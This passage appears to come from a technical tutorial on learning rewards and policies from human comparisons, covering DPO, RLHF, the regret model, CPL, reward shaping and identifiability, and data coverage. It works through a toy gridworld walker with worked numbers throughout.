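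The restatement introduces new problems. An arbitrary table of visits may not belong to any policy, because a walker has to enter a state as often as it leaves. Training must therefore search only among tables that satisfy this condition, which depends on how the map is laid out. The loss also contains the reference policy's occupancy measure, which is generally hard to compute. Nika and colleagues suggest treating the term that depends on it as a setting to tune, but that term differs from pair to pair, so a single value can only approximate it. Their error bound for DPO grows with the number of features needed to describe the visits, while their bound for RLHF grows with the number needed to describe the reward. In tasks with many steps, a simple reward often requires a complicated policy, in which case the bounds favour RLHF.

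Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, avoid the first two of these problems. They start from a formula for the optimal occupancy measure, which multiplies the reference policy's occupancy measure by e^(r/β) and divides by a single constant for the whole task. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two measures along a trajectory, leaving a DPO loss that gives later steps less weight. Because preferred and rejected episodes often differ in length, they also divide each episode's total reward by a measure of its length so that the constant cancels.

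The shortcut ignores the rule about entering and leaving. On the map with β = 1 and no discounting, the formula multiplies visits into the mud by e^(−1) and visits from the mud to the goal by e², so walkers would have to leave the mud 20 times as often as they entered it. Shi and colleagues concede that no policy may be able to reach the optimum in their formula, and call their loss a good approximation. They add that no loss of this type can rigorously optimise the objective in changing environments.

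*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the step scores of ordinary DPO to guide further training. It trains a second model on pairs of complete episodes and gives an agent that model's per-step log ratios as "implicit step rewards". If the environment has no randomness, these scores are advantages rather than rewards, but they still favour the same good actions. The agent collects new episodes throughout training, so its success is not evidence that an agent can learn without interaction.

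### What if people judge decisions and not outcomes?

Whether the 50% prediction at the slippery junction is a mistake depends on what the judge compares. Someone watching the two walkers might say that neither did better, since both made the same choice and one had bad luck. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, describe such a judge with the *regret* model. The regret of a step is the amount by which it falls short of the best available action:

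$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) = -A^*(s,a)$$

Here, V\* and Q\* are the values for a perfect planner, with no reference policy and no penalty. A\* is the *optimal advantage*, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with total optimal advantage in place of return.

On the original map, a perfect planner can earn a return of 2 from the start, the mud or the junction. Stepping into the mud has a regret of 1, walking from the junction into the pit has a regret of 2, and all other steps have none. The three routes therefore have total regrets of 1, 0 and 2. Each total is 2 minus the route's return, so both models predict the same choices. Knox and colleagues note that the models always agree when transitions are deterministic and the two trajectories share a start and run to the end.

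The two models can predict opposite choices between clips. One clip might show a walker stepping from the junction into the pit, and another a walker stepping from the start into the mud. A judge who adds up rewards prefers the pit clip 73% of the time, because its reward is 0 and the mud clip's is −1. A judge who compares regret prefers the mud clip 73% of the time, because its regret is 1 and the pit clip's is 2. The regret model also matches DPO on the slippery junction, where both walkers have the same regret. With the rare prize, the regret model predicts that the judge prefers the detour to the mud 73% of the time however the walk turns out, and DPO would then learn the right policy.

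Knox and colleagues think people usually consider where a clip starts and ends and how much luck it involved. In an earlier study of human comparisons in a gridworld, some of the same researchers found that regret fitted people's choices better than return. They don't claim that regret describes everyone's choices. To judge by regret, a person needs a good idea of what the best continuation would have been, which is easy on a small map but harder for a robot arm or a long software task.

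### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

Suppose judges compare regret, but an engineer fits a reward model believing they compare returns. The model learns an approximation of A\*, and the engineer trains a policy on it as if it were the reward. Knox and colleagues find that this does surprisingly little harm. With the exact A\*, the best action in every state scores 0 and worse actions score less, so a policy gets the highest possible total, 0, by taking the highest-scoring action each time. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever discount factor the engineer uses in training.

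The trouble comes from errors in the fitted scores. When all the clips have the same length, comparisons can't determine a constant added to every step's score. Suppose the walker could also circle at the junction, with a true score of −0.2 a lap, and the fit has added 0.3 to every score. Going to the goal then scores 0.3 and circling scores 0.1. A walker who picks the highest score still goes to the goal, but a planner who treats the scores as rewards circles forever, because each lap adds another 0.1.

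Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small gridworlds with simulated judges who compared regret. Planning with the fitted scores performed differently from picking the highest score in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the difference went the way they had predicted from whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of an episode moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

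The same confusion may have helped chatbots. In RLHF, developers commonly train a chatbot to make each reply score well without regard to the rest of the conversation. This would be short-sighted if the fitted score were a true reward, but Knox and colleagues point out that it is right if the score is an advantage, since an advantage already includes the effect on later turns.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

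If comparisons reveal advantages, and a policy's log probabilities are advantages, then a policy can learn from the comparisons directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, build a method of the same name, or CPL, on this observation. They replace the penalty for leaving a reference policy with a bonus for randomness, weighted by a number α that does the work of β. The soft advantage of an action is then α log π\*(a | s), and putting this into the regret model gives the loss

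$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\sum_{t}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^w \mid s_t^w) - \sum_{t}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)\right)\right]$$

The sums run over segments, which may begin and end anywhere. The two segments in a pair don't have to share a start, since the judge measures each step against what was possible in its own state. They don't have to run to the end, and chance may affect what follows an action. DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both begin in the same state. (Shi and colleagues object that CPL still compares only segments of equal length, which excludes many pairs of agent episodes.)

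Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons from such a judge and can represent that policy. When two segments differ only in their last action, how often the judge prefers one to the other determines the difference between the two actions' advantages. Comparing every action in a state this way determines their advantages up to one constant, and the rule that probabilities add up to 1 determines that constant. The same rule removes the arbitrary constant that made the planner go in circles.

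With limited data, many policies can have the same loss. In an example from Hejna and colleagues, judges compared only two of three actions and liked them equally. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fit the comparisons perfectly, but so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which favor the action missing from the data. To fix this, they multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1, which lowers the loss for policies that keep probability on actions in the data.

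CPL assumes that the judge measures regret against a best policy that is somewhat random, to the degree set by α, while Knox and colleagues measure it against a perfect planner. CPL needs this assumption because a policy's probabilities can't always match a perfect planner's advantages. The two actions at the start have advantages of 0 and −1, and with α = 1 a policy could match both only by giving the actions probabilities of 1 and 0.37, which add up to more than 1. The discrepancy does no harm when judges compare two actions in the same state, because only the difference between the advantages matters, but it can distort what the policy learns from clips that begin in different states. Hejna and colleagues also assume that the designer knows how heavily the judge discounts the future, which they admit would be hard to establish in practice.

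The largest risk is that the judges compare returns after all. They would then prefer the clip of the pit to the clip of the mud 73% of the time, and CPL would make the policy more likely to walk into the pit.

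## Which rewards can comparisons tell apart?

Many rewards fit the data equally well, even if judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the learner gets unlimited comparisons of complete routes. The table shows two that fit comparisons on the map as well as the original reward does. The early-payment reward adds 1 when the walker reaches the junction and subtracts 1 at the next step. The last column shows the step scores of the DPO policy at β = 1.

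| Step | Original reward | Early-payment reward | DPO step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to mud | −1 | −1 | −0.240 |
| Start to junction | 0 | +1 | +0.194 |
| Mud to goal | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Junction to goal | +2 | +1 | +0.566 |
| Junction to pit | 0 | −1 | −1.434 |

Under the early-payment reward, the three routes return 1, 2 and 0, as before. The step scores lower all three returns by 1.240. Both leave the differences between routes unchanged, so comparing complete routes cannot tell the rewards in the three columns apart.

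### Reward that moves between steps

Both alternatives are examples of reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add the change in potential to the reward of each step:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 on the map. The early-payment reward comes from a potential of 1 at the junction and 0 everywhere else. The DPO scores come from using the soft values as potentials.

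Ng and colleagues proved that shaping never changes which policies are best. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, it is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. They traced some well-known bugs in hand-designed rewards to bonuses that lacked this form. For example, if the walker could step back from the junction to the start, a plain bonus of 1 for reaching the junction would reward it for walking back and forth forever. With a potential, stepping back subtracts 1, so the loop adds nothing.

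Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards the comparisons leave open. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ give the same Bradley–Terry probabilities for every pair of complete trajectories if and only if some potential satisfies

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for every step that the walker can reach. The potential must be 0 where an episode ends and must have the same value, k, at every possible start. Steps that the walker can never reach may have any reward at all.

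We can check this on the map by counting. There are five step rewards, and the comparisons fix two numbers, the gaps between the three returns. The three numbers left free are the potentials of the start, the mud and the junction. The proof uses the steps that routes share. The routes through the junction to the goal and to the pit have the same first step, so any two rewards that fit the comparisons must differ by the same amount on both continuations from the junction. That amount is the junction's potential.

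### A new place to stop

This freedom is harmless for planning as long as the map stays the same, because all the rewards that fit have the same best policies. It is also harmless when a path disappears, because the remaining routes still differ by the right amounts. For example, someone who planned again after the rockfall beyond the junction, using the DPO step scores as rewards, would get −0.240 for the mud and −1.240 for the pit and correctly choose the mud.

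Adding a new option is more dangerous. Suppose a new map lets the walker stop at the junction, with no reward for stopping itself. Stopping there earns a total of 0 under the original reward and 1 under the early-payment reward, while going through the mud earns 1 under both. Stopping is therefore worse than going through the mud under the original reward but equally good under the alternative. If the potential at the junction were 3, stopping would beat every route on the map, even though the comparisons from the old map would be unchanged.

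This is consistent with the shaping theorem, which requires the stopping step to be shaped too. Under the early-payment reward, that step would then have a reward of −1, and stopping would be worth 0 again. But none of the compared routes stopped at the junction, so the −1 can't be inferred from the data.

Clips that end halfway could distinguish the original reward from the early-payment reward. Shaping changes a clip's total only through the potentials of its end points, so the total of a clip that ends at the junction depends on the junction's potential. A judge who adds up rewards prefers the first step of the detour to the first step into the mud 73% of the time under the original reward and 88% of the time under the early-payment reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry comparisons of all possible clips determine the reward of every possible step. Their proof allows some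 odd comparisons, such as a single step against an empty clip. If all clips have the same length, comparisons can't detect a constant added to the reward of every step, as the looping planner example showed. Skalse and colleagues leave the general effect of length limits to future work.

Which rewards can be told apart also depends on what the judges compare. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that regret has better identifiability properties than return. For Knox and colleagues, however, identifying a reward means finding one with the same set of best policies as the true reward. Regret comparisons can't determine the step rewards themselves, because shaping leaves every advantage unchanged. A judge who compares regret would therefore make the same choices under the original reward and the early-payment reward, even between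 clips that end halfway.

Assumptions can narrow the possibilities further. Requiring the goal to give the same reward from either side rules out the reward that gives 2 there from the mud and 1 from the junction. But a reward of 0 for the mud, +1 for the junction, +1 for the goal and −1 for the pit meets this requirement and still gives the right returns. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a similar result for rewards inferred from expert behaviour. If the reward depends only on the current state, the behaviour may determine it up to a constant, depending on how actions connect the states.

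### The zero point and the unit

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues uses the same constant k for every start because judges may compare routes from different starts. DPO compares only routes from the same start, or answers to the same prompt, so each start can have a different constant.

Suppose the walker sometimes begins at a second start, where two equally likely routes return 11 and 12. At β = 1 their implicit rewards are −0.620 and 0.380. The detour to the goal returns only 2, but its implicit reward is 0.760, higher than either. So implicit rewards can't show which start is better, although they can rank the routes from one start.

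Comparisons also can't determine the unit of reward if the judges' reliability is unknown. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability σ(αΔG), where ΔG is the difference in return and α measures reliability. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that only the product αΔG affects the choices, so doubling every return and halving every α leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. When several judges label the same pair, their answers show how reliable they are relative to each other, but not the common scale. If α can be negative, as it is for a judge who systematically picks the worse option, the sign of the reward is also undetermined unless at least one judge is known to have a positive α.

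In DPO, β reflects both the judges' noise and the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so measuring reward in the wrong unit gives the penalty the wrong strength. If the judges are more reliable than assumed, the policy still ranks the routes correctly but moves further from the reference than its designer intended.

Adding a second kind of question to the comparisons can fix both the zero point and the unit of the reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each answer has an average reward r and its own spread s. Adding the same constant to every average, or multiplying all averages and spreads by the same positive factor, leaves the preferences unchanged. The method therefore also uses the probabilities that an answer's reward exceeds two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If the rewards are normally distributed, each probability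 gives the distance from the threshold to r in units of s, and two such distances are enough to solve for r and s.

### Why a judge's mistakes help

Judges' mistakes are useful to the learner because, as the 1,000 judges showed, the share of mistakes reveals how far apart two returns are. If judges never made mistakes, the route with the higher return would always win, and the learner could find out only the order: detour, mud, pit. Returns of 2, 1 and 0 fit that order, and so do 100, 1 and 0.

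Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons of complete trajectories always leave the reward's scale undetermined, along with everything that noisy comparisons leave undetermined. Further ambiguities depend on the environment, and Skalse and colleagues do not list them all.

However, judges' mistakes help recover the size of reward differences only if the error rate depends on that size. Suppose judges pick the worse route 10% of the time, however large the difference is. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons then gives neighbouring routes rewards 1.63 apart, whether the goal is worth 2 or 200.

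Knowing only the order of the outcomes is enough to choose the best route when each route's outcome is certain. It isn't enough on the slippery map, where a walker at the junction reaches the goal half the time and the pit otherwise. If reaching the goal by the detour returns 1.5, the detour is worth 0.75 on average and the mud is better. If reaching it returns 10, the detour is worth 5 on average and the mud is worse. The order of the outcomes is the same in both cases. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses a similar choice between a safe action and a risky one to prove that error-free comparisons of returns need not identify the best policy. It also gives a counterexample that doesn't involve chance.

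Counting each policy's wins doesn't solve the problem, as the rare-prize example showed. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) gives a similar example for a judge who always picks the higher total reward.

Comparisons of gambles would help even if the judge never erred. Suppose the judge can choose either the mud route for certain or a coin toss between the detour to the goal and the detour to the pit. A judge who goes by average return is indifferent, which shows that the mud route's return is exactly halfway between the other two. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences over all such gambles determine the reward up to shaping and a positive scale factor, except at unreachable steps, where the reward can take any value. This is a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem.

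DPO also has no finite solution when the labels are error-free, because the loss keeps falling as the gaps between implicit rewards grow. The probability of the detour to the goal approaches 1 whatever β is, so β no longer keeps the policy close to the reference. The walker does very well on this map, earning nearly 2, but the size of the implicit rewards depends mainly on when the researcher stopped training.

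In experiments with synthetic navigation data, a program can label preferences without error by adding up the true rewards of two paths and marking the higher total as better. If the researcher then compares the size of the implicit rewards with the size of the true ones, a mismatch may have more to do with the labels than with DPO. Drawing each label at random with its Bradley–Terry probability avoids the problem. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) treats error-free preferences as a separate case and finds the reward with a linear program instead of a logistic fit. That suits the data better, but it can't recover the reward's scale, since twice the reward satisfies all the same preferences.

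### Reading a reward off a policy

Someone who knows how the environment works can try to run the soft Bellman equation backwards. Subtracting the value of the next state from an action's Q-value leaves the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

On the map with β = 1, the detour has a Q-value of 1.434 and leads to a junction with a value of 1.434, so its reward is 0. The mud has a Q-value of 1 and leads to a place with a value of 2, so its reward is −1. The same calculation gives the correct rewards for the other steps.

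The formula needs Q, but a policy and its reference provide only the advantage, Q − V. That leaves one constant free in each state, as Rafailov and colleagues note for language models. Adding 1 to both Q-values at the junction doesn't change the policy, but the formula then gives rewards of −1 for reaching the junction, +3 for going on to the goal and +1 for the pit. This is shaping again, with a potential of −1 at the junction. Knowing the map therefore lets us list the rewards that fit, but we need an extra assumption to choose among them.

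When outcomes depend on chance, a policy contains less information about the reward than comparisons do. Suppose the reward at the slippery junction is 2 for the goal and 0 for the pit, or the reverse. The detour's average reward is 1 in both cases, so the best policy is the same, but a judge who saw the outcomes would prefer the goal in one case and the pit in the other. Skalse and colleagues call this change *S′-redistribution* because it moves reward between the possible next states of one action. They prove that soft-optimal policies determine the reward only up to shaping and S′-redistribution. If someone spreads sand on the junction so that every walker reaches the goal, the detour's reward becomes 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's effects have changed, a reward that fits the old policy can give that action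 any average value.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty et al., 2021) used the backwards equation to recover rewards from expert demonstrations. The method learns a single Q-function and derives both the policy and the reward from it. Training favours rewards that are high for the expert's behaviour and low for the learner's own, with a penalty on large rewards. For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward, and the penalty selects one reward from the many that fit the demonstrations.

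In a small tabular gridworld, IQ-Learn produced a map of rewards that looked very similar to the one from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method for inferring rewards from demonstrations, and was more than three times as fast. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the total rewards that IQ-Learn assigned to episodes had a correlation of 0.99 with the true totals, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for two other imitation methods. IQ-Learn's correlation was lower on some other tasks, including a running robot (0.86) and the Atari game Pong (0.67).

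These results show that a Q-function can hold a lot of information about a reward, but the training data were demonstrations, not comparisons, and training on Hopper also involved interaction with the environment. A correlation between episode totals can't test the rewards at individual steps, because shaping changes the total only through the start and end of the episode. Garg and colleagues add that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't simply be reused elsewhere.

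### How far apart are two rewards?

Subtracting two rewards step by step is a poor test of recovery, since the original and the early-payment reward would count as different. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that first remove the differences that don't matter. One version starts by choosing any fixed policy and computing V, the average return it earns from each state under the reward being tested. It then replaces the reward with

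$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V(s) + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

which cancels shaping and S′-redistribution. Next it divides the result by its overall size, which removes the unit. Only then does it measure the distance between the two rewards.

If the fixed policy for the map is the reference policy, the original reward, the early-payment reward and the DPO step scores all become +1 for going from the junction to the goal, −1 for the pit and 0 for every other step. The distance between any two of them is therefore zero. If a learner had wrongly concluded that the mud carries no penalty, its reward would be 0.46 from the original, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart.

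A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. A small distance limits the harm from optimising the wrong reward, and a large distance guarantees that some change of policy would look harmless under one reward but do substantial harm under the other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that two older measures, EPIC and DARD, lack these guarantees. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states each, the correlation between distance and the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

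Calculating the distance exactly requires knowing the dynamics, and estimates from samples can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90, when the true distance was 0. The estimates for a partly wrong, a random and an opposite reward were 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71, so the ranking was right even though the numbers were too large. The distance is a good test in a small gridworld, where a researcher can calculate it exactly.

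### When the dynamics are a guess

Recovering a reward from a Q-function requires a correct map of where each action leads. Suppose someone wrongly believes that the detour ends in the mud half the time. They would then calculate the expected value of the next state as 1.717, and the formula would give the detour a reward of −0.283 when the true reward is 0.

A reward model fitted to fully visible trajectories avoids this problem, because it only has to add up the rewards of the recorded steps. But it needs the dynamics when the recordings don't show the state directly. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies this case. The learner sees noisy observations and uses a learned model of the environment to calculate a *belief*, the probability of being in each state. It then fits a reward to the comparisons as though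 these beliefs were right.

For example, suppose fog covers the map, but correct reasoning from each recording would still show for certain whether the walker was in the mud or at the junction. If the learner uses a slightly wrong model that gives the true place a probability of only 80%, it calculates that the two routes to the goal differ by 0.6 of a visit to the mud (0.8 − 0.2), when they really differ by one visit. The judges' choices imply a gap of 1 in return, so if the other rewards are known, the learner infers that the mud's reward is −1.67 instead of the true −1. More comparisons would only increase its confidence in the wrong value.

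Zolnouri and Cayci bound the error in the fitted reward by a sum of three parts:

$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\rho\sqrt{N}} + \frac{T B\,\varepsilon}{\rho\sqrt{\zeta}} + M\sqrt{\zeta}$$

Here d is the number of reward features, N the number of comparisons, T the length of a trajectory and ε the upper limit on the average error in the beliefs. B and M limit the sizes of the features and the reward weights, ζ is a stabilising constant, and ρ measures how informative the least informative comparison can be. More comparisons shrink only the first part of the bound. With the recommended ζ, the other two parts are proportional to the square root of ε when ε is small, so halving them requires reducing ε to a quarter of its value. In simulations, the actual errors behaved as the bound predicts.

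The bound is loose for long tasks because 1/ρ grows exponentially with the largest possible return, from about 10 if returns lie between −1 and 1 to about 22,000 if they lie between −5 and 5. The result also assumes Bradley–Terry judges, a reward that is linear in known features, and a model of the right type whose parameters are slightly off. It covers fitted reward models and doesn't extend to policies trained with DPO.

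Another assumption excludes most gridworlds. The proof requires that the same action taken in two different states often leads to the same next state, which keeps errors in the beliefs from building up. This rarely happens when moves are nearly certain and different cells lead to different cells. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

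## How much of the environment must the comparisons cover?

A learner can only get out of the comparisons what someone put into them. Suppose someone removes every comparison that involves the pit. Judges still choose between the mud and the detour to the goal, and with β = 1 the DPO loss reaches its minimum when the detour to the goal is 1.359 times as likely as the mud. The loss requires nothing else, so all three policies in this table fit equally well:

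| Policy | Mud, then goal | Detour, then goal | Detour, then pit | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enters the pit | 0.424 | 0.576 | 0 | 1.576 |
| Best policy π* | 0.393 | 0.534 | 0.072 | 1.462 |
| Usually enters the pit | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.900 | 0.158 |

In the last policy, the pit's implicit reward is 2.75 higher than the detour to the goal's, although the pit's true return is 2 lower.

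Training wouldn't normally go that far. If the policy has a separate parameter for each action, and plain gradient descent starts from the reference policy, training ends with probabilities of 0.304, 0.413 and 0.284. The walker enters the pit 28% of the time, up from 25% before training, because training raises the probability of the detour from 50% to 70% but lowers the chance of choosing the pit at the junction only from 50% to 41%.

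The comparisons can also leave out good routes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the DPO loss has no explicit gradient signal towards high-reward answers that are absent from the comparisons. If judges compared only the mud with the pit, nothing in the loss would favour the detour to the goal.

### Does a separate reward model avoid the problem?

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with three answers. (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the algorithm often used for the second stage of RLHF.) The reference policy gives the first two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has a probability of zero, even if the policy gives the third answer 90% of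 the time. RLHF can't produce that policy, because the penalty for giving an answer that the reference never gives is infinite.

According to the theorem that this example supports, every policy RLHF can reach with a reward model that fits the data best also minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that minimise that loss. The second part of the theorem depends on the reference probability being exactly zero. On the map, the reference policy enters the pit a quarter of the time. A reward model that scored the mud 1, the detour to the goal 2 and the pit 4.75 would fit the remaining comparisons perfectly, and a policy trained by RLHF with that model would enter the pit 90% of the time. Language models normally give every possible answer some probability, so the more useful question is which of the many solutions each method tends to find.

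Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some answers that were missing from the data, and DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such answers unlikely despite the faulty reward model, because its penalty applies to any answer the policy produces, including those missing from the data.

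### Measuring coverage

*Coverage* is how well the recorded behaviours represent those the trained policy might produce. The usual measure is a ratio called *concentrability*. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, define it for complete trajectories and for single steps:

$$C_{\text{traj}}(\pi) = \max_\tau \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^{\text{data}}(\tau)}, \qquad C_{\text{sa}}(\pi) = \max_{t,s,a} \frac{d^\pi_t(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}_t(s,a)}$$

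Here d(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ, and d_t(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s at step t. A ratio is large when the policy often does something rare in the data, and infinite when the data never contain it. If the reference policy supplies the data, both ratios are 4 for a policy that always takes the detour to the goal, because the reference takes that route a quarter of the time.

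The two measures can differ greatly in longer tasks. Suppose there are ten rooms in a row, each with two doors to the next room, and the data come from a walker who picks doors at random. The walker takes each door half the time, so C_sa is at most 2. But there are 1,024 complete routes, so C_traj is 1,024 for a policy that always takes the same one.

Coverage also depends on which policy we measure it for. With the pit removed from the comparisons, each remaining one includes the detour to the goal, so the data cover the best route very well, with a ratio of 2. But they don't cover policies that enter the pit, and DPO could return one of those. A guarantee for DPO therefore usually needs *all-policy* coverage, which limits the ratio for every policy that training might produce, rather than *single-policy* coverage, which limits it only for the policy we want.

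### How many comparisons does DPO need?

Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the DPO policy's score on the RLHF objective falls short of the best possible score by no more than a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\,V_{\max}\,e^{2V_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\max_{\pi\in\Pi} C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

H is the number of steps, V_max the largest possible return, N the number of comparisons and |Π| the number of policies training chooses among. The proof assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both trajectories in each pair come from the reference policy, that each action has only one possible result, and that Π contains the best policy. It also assumes that no policy in Π changes the log probability of any trajectory by more than V_max/β.

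That last assumption rules out the most extreme policies. On the map, it rules out the policy that enters the pit 90% of the time, because that policy makes the mud too unlikely. It still allows a policy that enters the pit 84% of the time, which only comparisons with the pit can rule out.

Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. Raising the largest return from 2 to 5, with everything else the same, takes about a million times as many. Jia and colleagues regard this exponential growth as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. The judges' mistakes show how large a gap is, but they fall from 12% of choices for a gap of 2 to less than 1% for a gap of 5.

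The bound is a poor guide to how many comparisons a particular task needs. For a policy within 0.1 of the best score on the map, it gives about 38 million comparisons, ignoring the constant and the logarithm. But about 2,000 labels on each of two pairs would determine each gap in return to within roughly 0.05.

The more important result is that the bound contains C_sa rather than C_traj. It matters because a policy may combine the first half of one recorded route with the second half of another. Fitted rewards could in principle be too high early in every recorded route and too low later, by amounts that differ between routes, so that the errors cancel in the recordings but not in the new combination. Jia and colleagues show that this can't happen much in states that appear often in the data. Many recorded routes enter and leave such a state in different ways, so if the errors before or after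 it varied a lot, some recorded totals would be visibly wrong.

This helps with walkers and robots, which can reach the same state by different paths, but not with a language model whose state is the whole text so far, since two different texts never lead to the same state. For such a model, step coverage is essentially the same as trajectory coverage.

### Why RLHF can manage with less

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares the coverage that DPO and RLHF need when each complete answer is a single choice and the reference policy supplies the answers. Its condition for DPO, *global coverage*, is that no policy can make any answer more than C times as likely as the reference does. This is demanding because C must be at least N when there are N possible answers.

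They prove that global coverage is sufficient and that DPO has no guarantee without it. With global coverage, if the implicit rewards have a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's answers, DPO's score falls short by at most a constant times C√ε. They object that the counterexample of Xu and colleagues relies on judges who never err and on arbitrarily large errors in the implicit rewards, so they construct one with small errors. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference policy never gives the third, and the implicit rewards of the other two are both 0.1 too low. With β = 1, the probabilities of those two add up to 90.5%, and the other 9.5% goes to the third. The policy's score is minus infinity, but only because of the penalty, and its average return may have changed very little.

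RLHF needs less coverage if the reward model's scores are bounded. If every score is between −R and R, the trained policy's divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, so the data only have to cover policies within that distance. On the map, if a reward model gives the two goal routes their true returns and can't score anything above 2, its worst error is to rate the pit as highly as the best route. The policy trained with RLHF then enters the pit 37% of the time, compared with 90% without the limit.

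DPO can get some of this protection without a reward model. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), proposed by Song and colleagues, trains on the DPO loss but also samples new answers from the policy and penalises their divergence from the reference policy, without a judge rating them. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summary to the reference summary 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO. HyPO's divergence was 49.0, compared with 69.0 for DPO. HyPO still won less often than PPO, so the missing penalty can't fully explain DPO's weaker results.

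For the walker, we can calculate this penalty at the junction without taking a step, because it depends only on the two policies' action probabilities there. We would still need to know which places the trained policy reaches, and the recordings show this only until the policy goes somewhere new.

A learner can also judge behaviour that is missing from the data if that behaviour shares features with behaviour in the data. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, each of 100 answers had 16 numerical features, and judges compared only 50 of the answers. Both DPO and RLHF made the best answer more likely, although it wasn't among the 50. In another simulation, 500 answers had no features in common, and the data contained half of them. DPO made the missing answers more likely on average, although it had no information about whether they were good.

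### Which pairs should judges compare?

The comparisons don't have to cover every pair. If we draw each route as a dot and each compared pair as a line, two lines are enough to connect the three routes on the map. Yang, Zhang and colleagues assume such a graph is connected when they derive the probabilities of individual answers from the differences between pairs. The error grows with the number of lines between the most distant dots. The graph has to include every route the policy could take. If it leaves out the route into the pit, it can still connect the two goal routes, but the walker might almost never take either of them.

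*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as an experimental design problem. With a fixed number of labels, the researcher chooses how often to draw each pair and judges that choice by how well the resulting DPO policy does on the RLHF objective.

If the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data include every behaviour, the choice of pairs affects how fast DPO learns but not which policy it reaches with unlimited labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies judges who don't follow Bradley–Terry. It mainly analyses Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that raises an answer's probability according to its average win rate against the answers in the data.

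Suppose judges prefer route A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. A beats both B and C. But if C makes up more than a quarter of the sampled routes, B has the highest average win rate because it beats C so often. IPO starting from a uniform reference policy then makes B the most likely route. DPO also wrongly ranks B first if the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons. No reward produced these preferences, so the learned ranking depends on how the pairs were chosen.

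Chen, He and colleagues prove that no single way of sampling answers makes IPO favour the overall winner for every set of preferences, although for each set with an overall winner, some way does. Sampling doesn't change the order in which IPO ranks answers if preferences get stronger the further apart two answers are in the ranking, as they do under the Bradley–Terry model, but it still affects the probabilities IPO assigns. Sampling the best answers more often can widen the gaps between these probabilities and make the policy less varied. If the policy generates the data for the next round of training, this can continue until it gives nearly the same answer every time.

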